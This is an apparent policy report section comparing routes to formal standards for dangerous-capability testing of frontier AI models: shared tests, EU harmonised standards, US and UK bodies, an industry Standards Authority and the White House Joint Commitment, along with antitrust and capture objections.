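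Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was an honest choice or an evasion. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and could then use them all at once if somebody relaxed or broke it. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider system, because they think AI progress should slow down now.

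Some developers already use perplexity as an early warning during training, and this is also its best use for meeting the legal duties on systemic risk. Perplexity can't show whether a model has reached a threshold for biology or cyber offence, because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. Pachocki acknowledges that the gap between perplexity and practical evaluations is a challenge.

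### One common test or common methods

Requiring every company to use the same test would give a regulator the clearest ranking. It would also save small developers the cost of designing their own tests and prevent companies from picking tests that suit their models. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which used one method for several companies, showed differences between their safeguards that readers could hardly have found in separate company reports.

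If every company used the same test, developers would soon learn what it rewards, and some would train for it, perhaps without meaning to. Any mistake in the test would also mislead all of them at once. For example, if its designers misjudged where beginners get stuck, every company would measure the wrong kind of help. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards that don't adapt could be harmful, because new abilities can appear abruptly and old questions leak into training data.

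With common methods, companies would agree on how to count attempts, treat refusals, choose tools, check for cheating and describe the people in a baseline, but each would write its own tasks, which leaves room to test for new dangers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) takes a similar approach and offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. However, two companies following identical rules could still use tasks of very different difficulty, and their thresholds would still be worded differently.

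There is a stronger case for common methods plus a small common test. A neutral organisation could keep the shared tasks secret, run them on every company's model with the same tools, and replace some of them each year. Each time it replaced tasks, it would need to run the old and new versions on the same models so that scores can be compared. If a model scores 80% on the old version and 50% on the new one, a later model's score of 60% on the new version is a sign of progress, even though it is lower than 80%.

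For the watch companies, the common test might be ten watches that an independent workshop keeps locked away. If one company's model repairs two of them and its rival's repairs seven, the regulator can fairly conclude that the rival's model is better at repairing watches. But if the first company's own tests show that its model can talk beginners through an alarm clock, the company must act on that result, regardless of its model's score on the watches.

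## Who could turn shared practice into a formal standard

A held-back test is useful only if every company has to take it, and the Forum can't require that. Its documents would also need rewriting before anyone could enforce them. For example, the Forum recommends "sufficient sample sizes" for large trials. A standard might instead require at least 70 people in each group, or a written reason for using fewer, and specify how assessors should check this. Legislation, regulation or a contract would then have to set consequences for ignoring the standard.

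Several bodies could do part of this work. Where no official date exists, the table gives a rough estimate, explained below.

| Route | Who decides | Stage in early December 2026 | Earliest likely date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European harmonised standard | The Commission requests it, European standards bodies write it, and the Commission accepts it | Apparently no request yet for Article 55 | End of 2028 | Presumption of compliance |
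| AI Office guidance | The Commission | General guidelines exist; work on single topics continues | A few months per topic | Not binding, but shapes enforcement |
| Revised Code | The AI Office runs the review; the Commission judges the result | The July 2025 text is in use | Autumn 2027 | A way to demonstrate compliance |
| International standard that starts as a US draft | Private standards organisations | Early drafting | About 2030 | Indirect, through SB 53 and the Code |
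| US executive order on cyber testing | The director of the National Security Agency | Signed in June 2026 | Already in place | Voluntary |
| UK best practice | The UK AI Security Institute, with developers | Plan published in October 2026 | Several years for a formal standard | None by itself |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planning | Early 2027 | Undecided |
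| White House Joint Commitment | The six companies that signed | First deadlines set | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

### European harmonised standards

A harmonised standard would give companies the most legal protection, but it would probably also take the longest to produce. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the Commission consults the AI Board and other interested parties, then sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. Experts from national standards bodies write a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the finished standard. The presumption of compliance begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

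The Commission's first request on AI, sent in May 2023, covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models. Article 40 also provides for requests on the duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission appears not to have made one for Article 55. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC has been working on the high-risk standards. A developer could borrow ideas from that work but can't use those standards to claim the presumption for a biology or cyber test.

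The Commission gave the two bodies about 23 months, until April 2025, to write the high-risk standards, and they missed the deadline. If it sent a request for general-purpose models in January 2027 and they kept to a similar timetable, the standard would be ready in December 2028, which is probably optimistic. The standard also shouldn't contain the test questions themselves, since many would be too easy for models by the time the national bodies voted.

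The Forum has no vote in this process, but its members' employees can join national committees and propose text from its reports. Article 41 also lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request or fail to deliver. These rules give the same presumption. But the Commission can't use this power yet either, because it hasn't made the request that must come first.

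### Guidance and a revised Code

The AI Office could act much faster by issuing guidance. The Commission opened a consultation on its general-purpose guidelines in April 2025 and published them less than three months later. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so a short note on sample sizes could change how they run trials without any amendment to the Code. A Forum report could help by showing that several developers already find a method workable.

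Changing the Code itself takes more work. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission for regular reviews, for example every two years. They wanted independent experts to take part, but thought a review could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. They would allow emergency updates with immediate effect only in very rare cases.

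Two years after the Code's publication is July 2027. If a review started in January 2027 and took nine months, the new text would be ready in the autumn. The Commission would then have to assess it.

One of the chapter's recitals gives developers a reason to propose improvements before then. In it, signatories recognise that a different method advances the state of the art and should be considered for wider adoption if developers can show that it is at least as safe and more efficient.

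Suppose five watch companies each plan a trial with 70 beginners who have the model and 70 who have only a search engine, for a total of 700 people. If the companies shared one search-engine group of 140, they would need only 490 people, and each result would be slightly more precise because its comparison group would be twice as large. The companies would have to use the same watches and time limits, and a badly run comparison group would spoil all five results. If the AI Office accepted these conditions, it could first describe the method in guidance, then add it to the Code at the next review.

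### US government standards

NIST, the US standards institute, has been trying out a procedure called "zero drafts" for AI. It collects comments, writes a preliminary text and gives it to private standards organisations, which can adopt, change or drop it. In September 2025, the Forum commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI. The Forum can suggest wording through such comments, but neither NIST nor the standards organisations have to accept it.

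An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so a draft that reached the International Organization for Standardization in 2027 would become a standard in about 2030. That standard could include wording from a Forum comment that no legislature had voted on. It could then matter in both California and the EU, because SB 53 and the Code both refer to international standards.

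The US Commerce Department also has a centre that tests frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and AISI now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In June 2026, President Trump gave national security agencies a larger role in testing through Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agencies build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

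An earlier draft of the order had a much longer review period, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). By July, the government was negotiating with companies over voluntary benchmarks and release timelines, and over who should get access to new models in the US and abroad.

The NSA could use the Forum's cyber thresholds in its benchmark, but outsiders could not tell whether it had. A company also could not easily show a European regulator that it had met a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors, and NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision.

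### The UK plan and the international network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its plan for technical best practice on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks appear while companies are still developing a model. It wants to work out better practices with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but it doesn't intend to impose requirements.

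AISI couldn't impose standards without new powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. They also describe its access to models before release as under threat. AISI can learn things from unreleased models that an ordinary standards committee would not, but a developer that dislikes a proposed practice can ignore it or stop sharing models.

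AISI also belongs to an international network of government institutes, which finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, the US and the UK. Industry leaders joined the discussions in Seoul that month. The guidance isn't law in any of these places, but EU officials might find it easier to cite a text from ten government institutes than one from the companies they supervise.

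### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for an industry-run authority began as a proposal for a US-led body. Constantin (2026), *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported on 14 July that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted the body to check frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. It would be based on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves.

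The idea soon had support in Washington. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one, and that its success would depend on design choices people were making at the time.

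The government's version then stalled. 李 (Li)'s *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the US news site The Information, says this was because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it got further involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch was publicly known by early December.

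According to Li, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors and audit organisations

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the US government's centre lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, but nobody had settled how the authority and the centre would divide the work. Membership was also undecided. The authority would set the criteria for which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could cover them later if their models became capable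 enough.

The comparison with FINRA overstates the AI authority's known powers. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep selling securities to the public. Stan reported in September that the AI authority's enforcement powers had not been set out. Unless a law or contract prevented it, a company that the authority expelled could still release models.

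Developers could still face some pressure to follow the authority's standards. A customer might refuse to buy from a developer that has no certified auditor. If a developer wrote in its SB 53 framework that it followed the authority's testing rules, California could penalise it for breaking them.

The authority would overlap with the Forum, since the same three companies are among the Forum's founders. Li describes the authority as better able to implement standards and take part directly in testing. The Forum could reasonably keep describing what companies do while the authority sets minimum standards, but the companies haven't announced such a division. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

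Some of the possible scientific advisers might not be independent. The list includes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's centre. Some people on the list hadn't been approached. If Barnes took the post while still leading METR, she would be advising the body that certifies auditors, and METR might need its certificate. The authority would need a rule that keeps advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

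### The White House Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan: internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, outside assessments, and a board-level committee to review progress.

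The government announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that would normally act against a company for misleading consumers about its promises.

The commitment had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed on with the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI.

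| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| End of 2026 | A published plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety |
| End of January 2027 | Its own minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by an independent committee of the board, as an aim |

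This could be the fastest way for a Forum document to affect what companies do. Each company has until the end of January to write minimum standards, and the Forum's reports on safeguards and testing are an obvious place to start. But each company chooses its own minimum, the last promise is only to "aim" for a meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It is also unclear who counts as a competent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in accreditation, but the question is fair. The planned Standards Authority might certify auditors, but the companies have promised to hire them by 31 December, and the Authority may not exist by then. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators, while the other four companies may have less to build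 on.

The agreement has had a mixed reception. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start".

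The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed rules that could have more legal force. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the rules would require public reporting and an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The SEC generally has at most 240 days after publishing an exchange's proposal to decide on it, so a decision could come by about August 2027. However, an exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list there, and this exchange is small.

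### Objections to standards written by industry

People who object to industry-written standards worry first that the rules will be weak. If three watch companies already run trials with 20 beginners in each group, they have a reason to make 20 the minimum, even though a trial that size would usually miss a rise in the success rate from 15% to 35%. They may be acting in good faith, since people tend to find their own methods reasonable, but they also know what a stricter rule would cost them.

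Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, uses the history of finance to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Events in 2008 support this. The five largest independent US investment banks had joined a voluntary SEC supervision programme, but by the end of September one had gone bankrupt, rivals had bought or agreed to buy two, and two had become bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

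FINRA is different because brokers can't leave it and carry on as before. The 2008 programme is more like the Joint Commitment and the executive order, in which the government takes part but companies join by choice.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accusing the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect.

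The cost alone could favour large companies. A $2 million certified audit would take 0.01% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $20 million. Open-weight developers could also face rules they can't follow. For example, they couldn't meet a duty to monitor every user's account, because they have no accounts to monitor. A better rule would limit how much a released model may help an attacker and let each developer choose how to stay below that limit. Some open-weight models might still be too dangerous to meet it.

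Leaving Meta and the open-model developers out of the first evaluations would spare them the cost, but it wouldn't settle the complaint, because they could later have to follow rules their competitors had already written.

Competition law is a further obstacle, and the Cohere chief's fear has a precedent. In the 1980s, US makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards association's meeting with about 230 people to vote against plastic conduit. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from an antitrust claim.

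The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally accept standard-setting if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can access the standard on fair terms. A purely voluntary standard from the Standards Authority would therefore be easier to defend but may be weak, while a compulsory one would need closer legal scrutiny. An agreement between rivals to delay their models would be riskier still, because it could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

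Government supervision can also help protect against antitrust challenges. In 1975 the US Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. When the AI companies dropped the plan for federal oversight, they also lost a possible source of legal protection.

### What the companies can contribute

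The best argument for involving developers is that they know things outsiders don't. Their staff have seen which elicitation techniques work on unreleased models and which safeguards attackers have broken, and much of that evidence is too sensitive to publish. A committee without that evidence might write a detailed rule for a kind of attack that no longer works. Developers also have money, and Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for computing power and attract excellent researchers.

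They can also act quickly. The three companies hoped to go from an announced plan to a working authority in a few months. A European harmonised standard would probably take at least two years after the Commission requests it, and the Commission doesn't seem to have done so. Rules made faster can be worse, but a testing method published in 2029 is little help with a model released next spring.

These are good reasons to let companies write drafts, but not to give them the final vote. An outside body can hear confidential evidence, and the AI Office can already demand documents from providers. A body funded by industry can also make independent decisions if companies must pay a fixed fee and can't withhold it after an unwelcome result.

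OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days before The Information's report, calls for complementary national and international standards, not just industry ones. These would include common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead.

A workable compromise would be for the watch companies to write the trial method together, because they know where beginners get stuck and how people cheat. Smaller repair shops and outside statisticians could then challenge the draft in public. A regulator would set the minimum number of beginners and could reject the whole method if the companies had picked watches that their models were bad at repairing.
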